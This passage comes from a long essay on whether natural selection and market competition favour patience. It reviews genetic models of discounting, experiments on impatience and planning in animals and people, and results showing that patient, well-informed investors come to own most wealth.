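If parents make complete copies of themselves, r is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so only population growth remains in the discount rate. Rogers says this is why his rate is higher than Hansson and Stuart's. An asexual animal in a constant population, or anything else that copies itself completely, would have no reason based on relatedness to discount benefits to its descendants. *Evolved Preferences*, a post on the Extropians mailing list, mentions a similar result for investors that reproduce asexually, among whom selection favours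 the least possible discounting.

Natural selection can still favor haste in organisms that copy themselves whole. Bacteria do this, and in rich broth they may double every hour. A copy made now will have become two by the time a rival makes its first copy an hour later, so the later copy is worth half as much. This is the same factor of two as before, but it comes from growth and applies every hour instead of every 29 years. This reason for haste disappears when the broth runs out and the population stops growing.

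Copying that is nearly complete has an intermediate effect. If each copy has a 90% chance of carrying the relevant trait, the formula adds −ln(0.9), or about 10.5% per generation, to the discount rate. This is less than 0.4% a year when spread over a human generation, but the full 10.5% a year for something that replaces itself every year. Frequent copying therefore has to be very accurate to produce long-run patience.

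### Why the 2% figure does not follow

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment on Rogers's paper, Robson and Szentes (2008) accept his general approach but show that his figure does not follow from it. One reason is that mothers have children at different ages. If a woman of 20 saves for her newborn daughter to use at 20, the savings must double in 20 years, which requires 3.5% a year. A woman of 30 doing the same has 30 years, so she needs only 2.3%. Rogers's derivation requires both women to be exactly indifferent about such saving, but no single interest rate can make them so. At 2.8%, the younger mother does best to save nothing for this purpose, while the older one would want to save more than she does.

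In Robson and Szentes's example, creatures live for at most three periods and receive income only at age two. Mothers save for their offspring, but the offspring use the savings at age one, when they are younger than their mother was when she saved. In equilibrium, no mother makes a gift that reaches her offspring at the age she was when she gave it. The interest rate then depends on how much resources improve survival at each age, and it doesn't reduce to a factor of two.

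They also object to Fisher's measure of reproductive value because it treats all newborns as equivalent, even though a daughter who receives a large gift is more likely to survive than a sister who receives nothing. In their example, parents who relied on Fisher's measure would save too little. A smaller problem is that Rogers's formula ignores the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit arrives. Since the 2.4% figure does not follow from Rogers's assumptions, its closeness to real interest rates is not evidence for those assumptions.

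*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) presents a later model that casts doubt on whether sexual reproduction makes individuals impatient at all. In the model, a parent divides its income between its newborns' survival and its own. Relatedness halves the value of helping the newborns. But the parent's own survival matters to selection only because it allows more births later, and those offspring will also carry half its genes. The same factor of one half therefore applies to income this year and income next year, so it cancels when the parent compares them.

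The remaining effect is indirect and may increase patience. Both parents benefit when either one feeds their young, so each gives less than would be best for the pair and keeps more for itself. Adults therefore survive better, which gives them less reason to discount the future. This result is clear-cut when a newborn's survival rises in proportion to the resources it receives. In other cases, a change in how much each additional gift raises survival could offset it.

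Rogers's halving still applies when a choice moves a benefit from one generation to the next, such as from children to grandchildren, but not when it moves a benefit from this year's children to next year's. This matters for Hanson's argument because concern for the distant future spans many generations, while most decisions an animal or a hunter-gatherer faces fall within one lifetime.

### Births, deaths and shared disasters

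The usual starting point for choices within a lifetime is Robson and Samuelson's model in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009). They leave relatedness aside and ask how selection would trade off births at one age against births at another. If each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's, selection favors a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate.

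Suppose half the animals in an asexual population survive each year, and each has one offspring at age one and two more at age two. Of 100 newborns, 50 reach age one and have 50 offspring, and 25 reach age two and have another 50, so the population stays constant. Since half the animals die between the two ages, one birth at age one is worth two at age two.

| Type | Offspring at age one | Offspring at age two | Total from 100 newborns | Change in numbers per year |
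|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 100 | none |
| Fair trade | 0.5 | 3 | 100 | none |
| Too patient | 0 | 3.5 | 87.5 | −6% |
| Too impatient | 1.5 | 0.5 | 87.5 | −11% |

The patient type gives up one early birth for one and a half later ones, but it still dies out because too few of its members live long enough to have the later births.

Some comparisons between species are consistent with mortality affecting the discount rate. Robson and colleagues note that predators typically kill a smaller share of birds than of ground-dwelling mammals of similar size. Birds also put more into maintaining their bodies, tend to live longer and invest heavily in rearing their young. This evidence is only suggestive, since birds differ from ground-dwelling mammals in many other ways.

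More danger does not always mean more discounting, however. In the general version of the example, the discount rate is the logarithm of the number Φ that satisfies

1 = x₁/Φ + x₂/Φ² + x₃/Φ³ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the births at each age to an animal that is still alive. Survival does not appear in this equation. If predators kill more animals of every age and the survivors breed as before, growth falls by as much as mortality rises and the discount rate stays the same. Danger raises it only once the survivors have more offspring, as they must if the population is not to disappear.

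Rogers found that even this effect was small for benefits that improve survival. Changing life expectancy at birth from 20 years to 80 barely affected the discount rates he predicted. In a population of constant size with high mortality, a person is less likely to live to receive a later benefit, but survival is worth more to those who do, because they have more children.

Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that annual mortality among our hunter-gatherer ancestors ranged from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, while population growth was close to zero. Adding growth to mortality gives a predicted discount rate of between 1% and 4% a year, well below many estimates of present-day impatience, some of which reach 12% to 20%.

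They propose that shared risk explains some of the gap. A drought or an epidemic affects everyone at once, and such shocks slow a population's long-run growth more than the same number of scattered deaths would. In the extreme case, a coin toss decides each year whether everyone lives or everyone dies. Average survival is the same as if a random half of the population died each year, but the population is certain to go extinct eventually.

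A shock that kills the same fraction of every age group does not change the best time to reproduce. It removes the offspring of early breeders and the late breeders themselves in equal proportion, so those who bred early stay ahead. Long-run growth falls, but the selected discount rate does not. Collins's *Impatience and aggregate risk* gives the example of a population that either doubles every year or is wiped out. Patience makes no difference after a wipe-out, so the preferences that survive are those suited to doubling.

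Suppose a human population grows by 2% in ordinary years, with a death rate of 2%, and once a century a disaster kills about 86% of people at every age. Natural selection then favors a discount rate of 4%, the sum of the growth and death rates in ordinary years. Adding the long-run averages would give only 2.9%, because long-run growth is zero and the average death rate is about 2.9%. Human history may have followed a similar pattern, since present-day hunter-gatherer populations often grow by more than 2% a year, which their ancestors could not have sustained without occasional collapses.

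Shared risk cannot explain rates of 12%, though, because human fertility limits the discount rate in the equation for Φ. If women had all their daughters at 28, the equation would become Φ²⁸ = number of daughters. Three daughters for each woman who reached that age would give a discount rate of 3.9% a year, and four would give 5%. A rate of 12% would require 29 daughters. Robson and Robalino claim only that evolution could account for moderate modern estimates, which is about the strongest claim these figures support.

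### How much is due to ageing

Another objection to Rogers is that ageing, not relatedness, accounts for most of the discounting in his model, and his own figures partly support this. In a fuller version of the model, a later benefit goes to whichever family member it would help most in genetic terms, including the person who made the sacrifice for it. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, Rogers calculates how a woman of 20 should value a survival benefit that arrives when she is 40. Her discount rate is 5.9% a year for the first five years, 5.0% for the next five, 1.2% for the five after that and 0.7% for the last five. It averages 3.2% over the 20 years, so the benefit is worth about half as much as one received now.

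The early rates are high because her reproductive value is falling. At 30 she has fewer births ahead of her than at 20, so keeping her alive adds less to later generations. By her late thirties, the benefit can go to a child who is about to start a family, and waiting a few more years reduces its value only slightly.

The objection holds for decisions within a lifetime, but ageing cannot explain discounting over centuries. In Rogers's model, people of every age discount delays of more than 50 years at about 2%. Each birth starts a new life with all its reproduction still ahead, so the young replace the reproductive value that the old lose. Relatedness, however, halves with every generation and never recovers. If people reproduced by cloning and the population stayed constant, the high discount rates in early adulthood would remain, but the long-run rate would fall to zero.

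Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, find a different age pattern when they measure benefits in energy, which an animal can spend on growth, survival or reproduction. They consider species, such as humans, that mostly grow before they reproduce. For a child, neither population growth nor the risk of death affects the choice between food at five and food at eight. The child must live to maturity for either meal to matter, and neither meal directly brings its first birth forward. But food at five makes the child bigger sooner, and a bigger child can gather more food, so the benefit of early energy compounds. The rate of return is highest in infancy and falls as the child approaches full size.

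An adult's discount rate in this model is the sum of the death rate, the population growth rate and the rate at which the energy needed for a birth increases. Mortality and the energy needed for a birth both eventually rise with age, so the discount rate over a whole life is U-shaped. Gifts of food from adults to children flatten the U, because they move energy to the people who get the highest return from it. Perfectly efficient gifts would lower everyone's rate to the rate of population growth. Chu and colleagues expect real gifts to be less efficient, because fathers may be unsure which children are theirs and a child can lose its support when a parent dies.

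| Model | Children | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Low | Highest | Intermediate |
| Chu and colleagues | High at birth, then falling | Low around maturity | Rising |
| Robson and colleagues | Positive, falling with age | Above growth plus mortality | Below growth plus mortality |

Robson and colleagues get their pattern from the earnings of hunter-gatherers, whose productivity rises until about age 45. If parents give more to their newborns as they earn more, each additional gift achieves less. Before 45, income is therefore more valuable to a parent now than it will be next year, and after 45 the effect reverses.

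These predictions differ largely because the models measure different things, such as chances of survival, energy or income. That makes the theory hard to test against people's choices. Almost any relationship between age and patience would fit one of the models, and an experiment that offers money does not show which one applies.

### What this means for longer horizons

In these models, selection increases patience only in populations whose discount rate is above the favoured rate. Once a population reaches that rate, further competition keeps it there, however intense or prolonged. Selection is also weak close to that rate, because slightly mistimed births reduce growth very little. People could therefore differ noticeably in patience for thousands of years without either the more patient or the less patient replacing the other.

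The favoured rate can still change if a population starts to live or reproduce differently. With Rogers's formula, doubling the generation length to 58 years would cut the long-run rate from 2.4% to 1.2%. More faithful inheritance could have a larger effect, and here the genetic models come closest to supporting Christiano. He expects machine intelligence to let each generation control the next one's values, which would bring the formula's relatedness term close to 1. If such agents filled a world with no room left for growth, selection would favour very little discounting between generations. While they were expanding into empty territory, it would favour discounting at the rate at which they could multiply.

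All of this concerns patience, not the ability to plan. An animal could have inherited a discount rate of 2.4%, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 42 years, without being able to imagine events a week away.

Robson and Robalino suggest that selection could also have produced a discount rate that adjusts to the surroundings, so that the same genes would make people more patient in some conditions than in others. If so, people could become more patient within a single generation as their circumstances changed, without any further selection.

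## How far ahead animals and people look

Animals and people in experiments are much less patient than the genetic models predict. An estimate based on mortality and population growth put the discount rate of ancestral humans at 1% to 4% a year. In one classic experiment, however, food lost 75% of its value to pigeons in the first second of delay. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed. The gap is far larger for the pigeons. A bird with an even chance of dying within a year has about a 2 in 100 million chance of dying in any given second, so the risk of dying during the delay justifies almost no discounting.

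The gap could mean that selection has left animals far too impatient, that waiting has drawbacks besides the risk of death, or that the experiments measure something other than patience.

### Small rewards now or larger ones later

In the standard experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between a small amount of food after a short delay and a larger amount after a longer one, learning the amounts and delays from experience. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) describes three such experiments in which the later option gave three times as much food. Rats chose it 20% of the time and pigeons 3%. In one of these experiments, the pigeons got about a third of the food they could have had.

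Monkeys look only a little further ahead. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) let four rhesus monkeys choose between drinks that differed in size and came after delays of zero to six seconds. A delay of between 1.3 and 2.6 seconds halved a drink's value to them. Choosing the sooner drink saved no time, because a blank screen afterwards made every trial equally long.

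Chimpanzees and bonobos will sometimes wait a minute or two for more food. In *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, Rosati and Hare (2013) let 23 chimpanzees and 15 bonobos choose between one piece of fruit immediately and three pieces after a delay. Chimpanzees waited on 63.9% of trials when the delay was one minute and 54.5% when it was two minutes, and bonobos waited on 55.3% and 47.3%, respectively. While they waited, the apes scratched, whimpered and banged on the bars about three times as much as they did after choosing the single piece.

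Waiting was not obviously the right choice on every trial. A 30-second pause followed each trial, so an ape that took one piece immediately got about two pieces a minute. Waiting one minute for three pieces gave the same rate, and waiting two minutes gave only 1.2 pieces a minute. An ape that always waited would still have eaten the most, because each session had a fixed number of trials. But an ape that judged by how fast food arrived would have looked impatient.

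### Impatience in people

Experimenters usually ask people to choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum later, and vary the larger sum to find how large it must be for people to wait. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, combined 927 estimates from 56 studies. The average annual discount rate was 80% and the median 37%, and individual estimates ranged from below zero to more than 1,000%.

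Matousek and colleagues argue that selective publication inflates the average discount rate. A noisy experiment will sometimes produce a negative rate and sometimes a very high one, but only the negative rate looks like a mistake. If researchers discard the negative results and publish the high ones, the published average is too high. Four methods of correcting for this gave averages between 15% and 33%, and Matousek and colleagues prefer 33% as the most cautious correction. They concede that the correction may be off, because many experiments offer only larger sums for waiting and so could never have found a negative rate.

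Economists express these rates as the extra payment a person needs for waiting. At 33%, a person values $100 now and $133 in a year equally, so a reward loses about a quarter of its value when it is delayed by a year. Even the lowest corrected average, 15%, is several times the rate the genetic models predict.

Measured discount rates also depend on the setting. Matousek and colleagues found that people were less patient about health than about money, and that laboratory experiments and all-student samples produced higher rates than field experiments and mixed samples. Using real rather than hypothetical money made no systematic difference. Growiec and Prettner (*The Paradox of Doom*, 2025) add that models of whole economies typically use a rate of about 5% a year, which has to fit actual interest rates and saving. So there is no single human discount rate to compare with the prediction,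 and a person who demands a 33% return in a laboratory may accept 5% when saving for a pension.

Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, cite a survey of 53 countries in which people discounted rewards by 46% over a year. Average yearly mortality in those countries was 0.148%, about 300 times smaller. They propose that much of the difference comes from what a person could do with a reward in the meantime. Someone sleeping on the street who gets rent money today is safer, healthier and better able to work until a later payment would have arrived. They would lose these benefits by waiting, even if the later payment were certain. The model therefore predicts that people with few possessions will be impatient and become more patient as they accumulate more, because each addition then makes less difference. It shows that such lost benefits could produce steep discounting without any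 risk, but it does not measure how much of the 46% they explain.

### Why preferences reverse

People and animals also discount in a way that a constant rate cannot describe. Many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but would choose $100 in a year over $50 in six months, an example from *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*. Both choices offer an extra $50 for waiting six more months. The usual description is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by D has the weight

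1/(1 + kD)

A larger k means steeper discounting. If k is 0.25 per month, a reward six months away has a weight of 1/2.5, or 0.4, and one a year away has a weight of 1/4, or 0.25. An agent that discounts at a constant rate and also gives the six-month reward a weight of 0.4 would give the one-year reward a weight of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

| Choice | Hyperbolic value of $50 and $100 | Constant-rate value of $50 and $100 |
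|---|---|---|
| $50 now or $100 in 6 months | $50 and $40 | $50 and $40 |
| $50 in 6 months or $100 in 12 months | $20 and $25 | $20 and $16 |

The hyperbolic agent switches to the larger sum when both are six months further away, but the constant-rate agent never does, because the extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion.

People's preference for immediate money is usually weaker than this example suggests. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, use a simpler model in which any delayed reward loses a fixed share of its value and the rest is discounted at a constant rate over time. They estimate the fixed loss at about 6% for money and 25% for other rewards.

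Peter Sozou showed in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) that a hyperbolic curve can be a sensible response to danger. With a known, constant hazard λ, the chance that a reward survives a delay D is e^(−λD). Now suppose the agent does not know λ. It thinks low hazards are likelier than high ones, with probabilities that fall off exponentially around an average of k. Averaging the chance of survival over all possible hazards gives

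∫ e^(−λD) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kD)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic weight. A reward that is still there after six months was probably never in much danger, so the agent has less reason to discount the following six months. With k at 0.25, the discount rate starts at 25% a month and has dropped to 10% a month by a delay of six months. Tannira and Bettencourt extend the result to other beliefs about the hazard, and the surer the agent is of the true hazard, the closer its discounting comes to a constant rate.

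Sozou's derivation explains why preferences differ between near and distant choices, but not why people abandon their plans. If both sums are still on offer after six months, the agent that chose $100 in a year over $50 in six months has learned that the hazard is probably low, and its estimate falls from 25% to 10% a month. The $100 is now worth 100/(1 + 0.6), or $62.50, so the agent keeps waiting. A person who takes the $50 at that point must have some other reason.

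The derivation also does not easily explain why animals discount so steeply. It would account for the choices of even the most patient of the four rhesus monkeys only if drinks vanished at an average rate of one every 2.6 seconds. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, doubt that interruptions in nature are nearly that frequent. They also report that birds and people did not become keener on the sooner reward when experimenters interrupted their waiting.

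### A short-sighted rule that works in the wild

Stevens and Stephens argue that an animal looking for food seldom has to choose between two mutually exclusive rewards. A woodpecker that finds insects in a tree chooses whether to keep searching that tree or fly to another. If it leaves, it will soon face the same choice again, and if it stays, it can still leave later. Animals tend to make such decisions well. Across many species, they search a patch more thoroughly when the next one is further away, as they should.

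In an experiment that Stevens and Stephens describe, Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays the same problem in two forms. In the either-or form, a jay waited through a pause and then chose between two food pellets soon and four later. In the foraging form, it waited through the same pause, received two pellets, and then chose whether to stay for two more or leave and start again. The amounts and total times were the same in both forms. In the foraging form, the jays mostly chose whatever brought more food in the long run, but in the either-or form they took the sooner pellets far too often.

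A single rule could produce both results. Suppose the jays compare only how quickly each option delivers its next food and ignore the pause after a meal. If the pause lasts 90 seconds and the jays choose between two pellets after 5 seconds and four after 60, the rates in pellets per minute are as follows:

| Comparison | Taking two pellets | Going for four | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, including the pause | 1.3 | 1.6 | Four pellets |
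| The rule in the either-or form | 24 | 4 | Two pellets |
| The rule in the foraging form | 1.3 | 2.2 | Four pellets |

In the foraging form, a jay that leaves must wait through the pause before the next food arrives, so the rule has to count that pause. In the either-or form, the pause is already over when the jay chooses. Simple algebra shows that in the foraging form the rule always picks the option with the higher long-run rate, not just with these numbers. The rule may even work better than comparing long-run rates directly, because animals judge short times more accurately than long ones. They can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 from 13.

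So selection could have given jays a rule that extends only to the next meal and still feeds them well over a lifetime. The exact rule is uncertain because later tests that Carter and colleagues cite found that jays do not follow this one strictly. The difference between the two forms is better supported. Carter and colleagues found it in students who earned quarters for waiting up to 90 seconds, both when they walked between stations and when they sat at a single computer. Programming errors affected the first of these experiments.

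The best evidence comes from a foraging task that Blanchard and Hayden gave the same four monkeys on the same days. Staying in a patch brought a quick drink that got smaller each time, while leaving brought a full-sized drink after a delay of up to 12.8 seconds. If a two-second delay really halved the value of a drink to the monkeys, they should have stayed long after the drinks had become tiny. All four left much earlier, close to the best possible time. A monkey that was unusually impatient in one task on a given day was no more impatient than usual in the other. After excluding extreme cases, however, the experimenters found that three of the monkeys stayed slightly too long, so they may have been somewhat impatient.

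Hayden (2016), in *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, reviews studies of animals choosing between sooner and later rewards and concludes that choosing the sooner one is very weak evidence of impulsiveness. Animals may choose it because they do not account for the delay after a reward. But some impatience remains in natural settings. *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* tested wild toutouwai, a New Zealand robin, by placing better food further away. Some birds travelled for it, while others always took the nearer food. Taking the nearer food may suit a small bird that burns energy quickly and hunts prey that can escape.

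Natural conditions might also explain why bonobos waited less than chimpanzees. Stevens and Stephens point out that bonobos live where food is more plentiful, so a wild bonobo that gives up on one source soon finds another.

These results remove much of the apparent conflict between animal impatience and the genetic models. Selection acts on how an animal trades this year's offspring against next year's, and we can infer little about that from a discount rate measured over seconds of waiting for a drink.

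### Tests of planning in jays, apes and ravens

An ape that waits two minutes for fruit on a table in front of it needs patience but hardly any foresight. Researchers therefore test planning by checking whether animals prepare for a situation that has not yet arisen.

*Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton, 2007) describes an experiment in which jays woke to breakfast in one compartment and to none in another. When later allowed to store food, they put about three times as much in the compartment without breakfast. In a second version, one compartment served peanuts and the other dog food, and the jays tended to store in each the food it lacked. They had not been able to store food during training, so earlier rewards could not have taught them where to store it.

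Simpler explanations that don't require a jay to imagine the next morning are still possible. The jays may have associated one compartment with hunger, and this may have prompted them to store more food there. In the second version, both compartments provided breakfast, so hunger cannot explain the result, but an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around could.

Mulcahy and Call tested bonobos and orangutans in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006). The apes first learned to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and left the apes with useful and useless tools before moving the apes to another room. An hour later the apes returned to a working apparatus, but they could use only the tools they had taken with them and brought back. Several apes succeeded more often than expected by chance, though individuals varied widely. One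 bonobo and one orangutan also succeeded after an overnight delay of 14 hours.

The apes did worse in a control test that rewarded them for bringing back the right tool but had no apparatus to use it on, which suggests that they didn't carry tools simply because they associated them with food. One objection is that the apes already wanted the food when they picked up the tool, so they may not have foreseen a need that they did not yet feel.

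In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone. They later took the box away and offered the birds a choice of objects. The ravens usually took the stone and used it when the box came back, 15 minutes later in one test and 17 hours later in another. They also saved tokens that they could exchange for food. Their success is more surprising because ravens do not normally use tools in the wild.

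Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected in *Flexible planning in ravens?* (2017) that the stone had earned the ravens food many times before. An object repeatedly paired with food acquires a value of its own, so a bird may pick it up whatever it expects to happen next. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated animals that learned only from such pairings, gave them the ravens' training and tests, and obtained similar choices. This kind of learning is therefore enough in principle to explain what the ravens did. Their choices cannot establish that they have foresight, though Lind's result does not rule it out.

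A better test makes the right object depend on what is coming, so that an animal can't identify it from past rewards alone. Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). Each crow saw one of two baited devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and reached the device ten minutes after that. The crows tended to choose the tool that fitted the device they had seen, and passed over tools that had been useful before. This comes closest to meeting the standard for a plan because the choice changed with the expected consequence, though that consequence was only ten minutes away.

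Some animals find it hard even to learn longer intervals. According to *Mandrills learn two-day time intervals in a naturalistic foraging situation*, mandrills that foraged in their group learned an interval of two days. In an earlier experiment, rhesus monkeys failed to learn that a favourite food would still be there after one hour but gone after 25 hours. The tasks differed too much to compare the two species fairly, and an animal can learn an interval without planning for what comes at the end.

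The strongest evidence supports planning over minutes, and perhaps overnight, in a few apes and members of the crow family. None of these experiments comes close to showing that an animal plans for the next season, as farmers do every year. Behaviour and physical traits that serve the distant future without planning are much more common. *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* gives the example of male primates, whose large canine teeth appear late. A young male could use them for defence, but other males would treat him as an adult rival and might kill him. The delay protects him for years without any planning on his part.

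Patience and planning can also differ within a species. Bonobos gave up the larger reward about half the time when they had to wait two minutes for it, yet a bonobo kept a tool overnight. An animal gives up almost nothing by keeping a tool, so this takes little patience, while waiting for three pieces of fruit on a table involves little planning.

### Where planning helps an animal survive

If planning is useful, we need to explain why it is rare. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (2020), Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver looked for conditions that favour planning. They simulated a prey animal crossing a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. Some prey acted by habit, repeating routes that had worked before, while others planned by simulating possible moves and the predator's responses before each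 step. Mugan and MacIver varied how far the animals could see and how many obstacles the grid contained.

Planning gave little advantage when the prey could see only a short distance, as underwater, because by the time it saw the predator it had few options left to compare. Longer vision, as on land, made planning more useful only in some terrain. On open ground the predator could see the prey wherever it went, so a clever route was hardly better than a direct one. In dense cover the two seldom saw each other from a distance, and habit worked about as well as planning. Planning helped most in a mix of open ground and thickets, like a savanna, where the prey could often see the predator in time and use the cover to hide.

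The simulation suggests that planning helps when an animal gets information early enough to act on it and when different actions lead to very different results. It models only one kind of encounter, and real animals, if they plan, also do so when finding food and dealing with rivals. Its plans cover a single chase, so at most it explains how planning horizons of seconds or minutes could have evolved.

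Longer horizons may be rarer because fewer situations reward them. An animal can see a predator across a clearing, but it cannot see next winter coming. Winters are also regular enough that an evolved reaction, like the squirrel's, can prepare an animal for them without a plan. Planning months ahead is better than such a reaction mainly when the distant future differs from what the animal's ancestors faced and the animal can still predict it. Few animals are ever in that position, but the first farmers were, because sowing and storing grain were too new for selection to have given them an instinct for either.

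## Why patient investors should end up owning most wealth

In models of wealth, the investor with the lowest discount rate gains on everyone else, however patient the others already are. In the genetic models, by contrast, selection stops favouring patience once a population reaches a certain discount rate. Selection here acts on fortunes, which grow when their owners save and shrink when they spend, so patience affects growth directly. Investors, the example Christiano appeals to, are therefore the clearest theoretical case of selection for patience.

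### Ramsey's conjecture

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, ended a 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that a society whose members differ in patience would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) describes how economists later examined this idea in a model economy where households earn a wage and a return on the capital they own, such as machines and buildings.

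The return on capital falls as capital accumulates, because each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Roughly, a household saves while the return is above its discount rate and spends its capital while the return is below it. Suppose one household has a discount rate of 2% a year, another has 5%, and capital earns 4% after wear and tear. The patient household buys capital and the impatient one sells. This continues until the return falls to 2%, by which time the impatient household has nothing left to sell.

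Robert Becker proved in 1980 that such an economy can stay constant only when the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. A tiny difference in patience is enough, so a household with a discount rate of 2.0% would displace one with 2.1%. Becker assumed that households cannot borrow. At about the same time, Truman Bewley showed that the impatient do even worse if they can borrow, because their consumption drops to zero after a finite time.

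Becker's proof left open whether an economy would ever reach this state. Mitra and Sorger prove that it does if households adjust their saving continuously. From some date onwards, the most patient household owns all the capital, even if it began with none. The result does not always hold if households decide once per period. Economists have constructed examples that cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which the most patient household keeps returning to owning nothing.

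Even investors who owned all the capital would not necessarily receive all the income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's historical share of income in developed countries at between 20% and 40%, with the rest going to workers.

Every household in these models lives forever and foresees all future wages and returns. The theorems therefore don't show how much patience helps someone who forecasts badly.

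### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, model investors who disagree about the future. They assume complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on any possible event, such as a security that pays $1 if next summer is dry. They find that an investor's survival in these markets depends only on the investor's discount factor and accuracy of beliefs.

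A companion paper by Blume and Easley (2006), *The Market Organism*, combines the two in a survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the discount factor, p is the true probability of each event and q is the investor's estimate of it. The sum is zero when every estimate is correct and grows as the estimates get worse. If an investor's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption shrinks towards zero over time.

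Take two investors with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such an investor spends a fraction 1 − β of their wealth every year and invests the rest. With yearly discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, one spends 2% and the other 5%. If both earn the same return, the ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the other's grows each year by a factor of

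0.98 / 0.95 = 1.032

The ratio of their consumption grows at the same rate, because each spends a fixed share of their wealth. The ratio doubles about every 22 years and grows about 22-fold in a century.

If the two investors start with equal wealth, the impatient one consumes two and a half times as much at first and continues to consume more for 29 years. After a century, though, the patient investor owns about 96% of their combined wealth. A patient investor who starts with only 1% of the combined wealth needs about 148 years to reach half. Selection on people is slower, and a group with a 10% advantage per generation took about 1,200 years to grow from 1% to half.

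Now suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin every year, and that one security pays out on heads and another on tails. Investors with logarithmic utility divide their money between the two in proportion to the chances they believe in. The impatient investor knows the coin is fair and splits the money evenly. The patient one thinks heads has a 62% chance. When heads comes up, the patient investor's wealth grows by a factor of 0.62/0.50, or 1.24, relative to an even split, and when tails comes up it changes by a factor of 0.38/0.50, or 0.76. One of each gives

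1.24 × 0.76 = 0.942

That is a loss of 5.8% over two years, and patience adds only 6.4% in the same time. The loss cancels nearly all of that advantage, and at an estimate of 62.3% it cancels all of it.

| Patient investor's estimate of heads | Patient investor's wealth after a century, as a multiple of the other's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22 |
| 55% | 14 |
| 60% | 2.9 |
| 62% | 1.2 |
| 65% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.004 |

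The table assumes equal starting wealth and 50 heads in the hundred tosses. Most people who believed the chance of heads was 62% would notice their mistake after a few dozen tosses. But real investors bet on many things at once, and the losses from smaller errors add up. With ten independent coins a year, believing that each has a 54% chance of heads is enough to cancel the advantage.

Differences in patience can also keep market prices wrong. When investors are equally patient, money moves towards those with the most accurate beliefs, and market prices come to reflect those beliefs. Blume and Easley show that wealth then shifts between investors exactly as a careful statistician would shift belief between competing theories. If one investor is much more patient than the rest, prices settle on that investor's beliefs even if they are wrong. In the example, a patient investor who believes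 heads has a 60% chance would end up owning nearly everything, and the market would price heads at 60% permanently.

Hanson's long view requires both patience and good planning, but in this index more of one can make up for less of the other. Little foresight is needed, since the accuracy that counts is about next year's coin, not the next century. Selection on wealth rewards saving whatever the reason for it, so somebody who spends 2% a year out of family habit and splits the rest by the odds does just as well as somebody who does the same because of a plan.

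### How much risk to take

Hanson mentions evolutionary finance in *Long Views Are Coming* as a way to work out what investment organisations would look like if they could reinvest everything and selection favoured the fastest-growing. Such organisations would all save as much as they could, so which grew fastest would depend on how they invested. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, recount Blume and Easley's earlier result that, among investors who save at the same rate, those who have accurate beliefs and maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth drive out all others. Investors call maximising expected log wealth the Kelly rule.

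Suppose an investor can bet every year on a fair coin flip, tripling the stake on heads and losing it on tails.

| Share of wealth staked | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Wealth after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but that average comes from a few investors who throw only heads, and everyone else is ruined. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes 25%, which makes wealth grow fastest over a typical run. An investor who has accurate beliefs but is too timid, and so stakes only 10%, will fall behind an equally timid one who overrates the chance of heads and so stakes 25%. Selection on wealth can therefore favour a mistake that offsets another fault.

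In the 2006 model, attitudes to risk no longer affect who ends up owning most wealth, because investors also choose how much to save. That result depends on total output staying within bounds or growing slowly enough, which is a strong assumption for a modern economy.

### How impatient people stay rich

Real markets are far from complete. Few people can sell a claim on their wages thirty years from now or insure against a disappointing career. Coury and Sciubba prove that in incomplete markets an impatient investor with wrong beliefs can survive alongside a patient one with correct beliefs and permanently influence prices.

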